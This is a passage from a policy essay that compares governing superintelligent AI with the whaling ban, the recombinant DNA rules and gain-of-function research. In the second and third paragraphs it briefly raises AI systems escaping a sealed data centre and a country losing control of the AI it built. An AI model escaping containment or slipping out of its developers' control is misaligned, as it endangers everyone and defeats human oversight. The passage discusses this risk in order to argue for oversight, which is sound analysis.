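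Defection would also have different consequences. When Japan left the IWC, it kept hunting a limited number of whales in its own waters, and the ban continued to protect whales elsewhere. One country that left a superintelligence treaty and lost control of the AI it built could endanger everyone.

The rules for recombinant DNA research are still a useful model for developing AI systems in stages, as long as those systems are too weak to escape from a sealed data centre. Developers could test particular fears, as the NIH scientists did with mice, and relax the rules only where the results justified it.

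Of the five cases, gain-of-function research is the closest to an AI system that might be able to escape. A virus that escaped and spread easily might be impossible to contain, so researchers can't measure the risk by letting accidents happen. Governments responded by adopting procedures, but experts' estimates of the risk still differed by a factor of millions when funding resumed.
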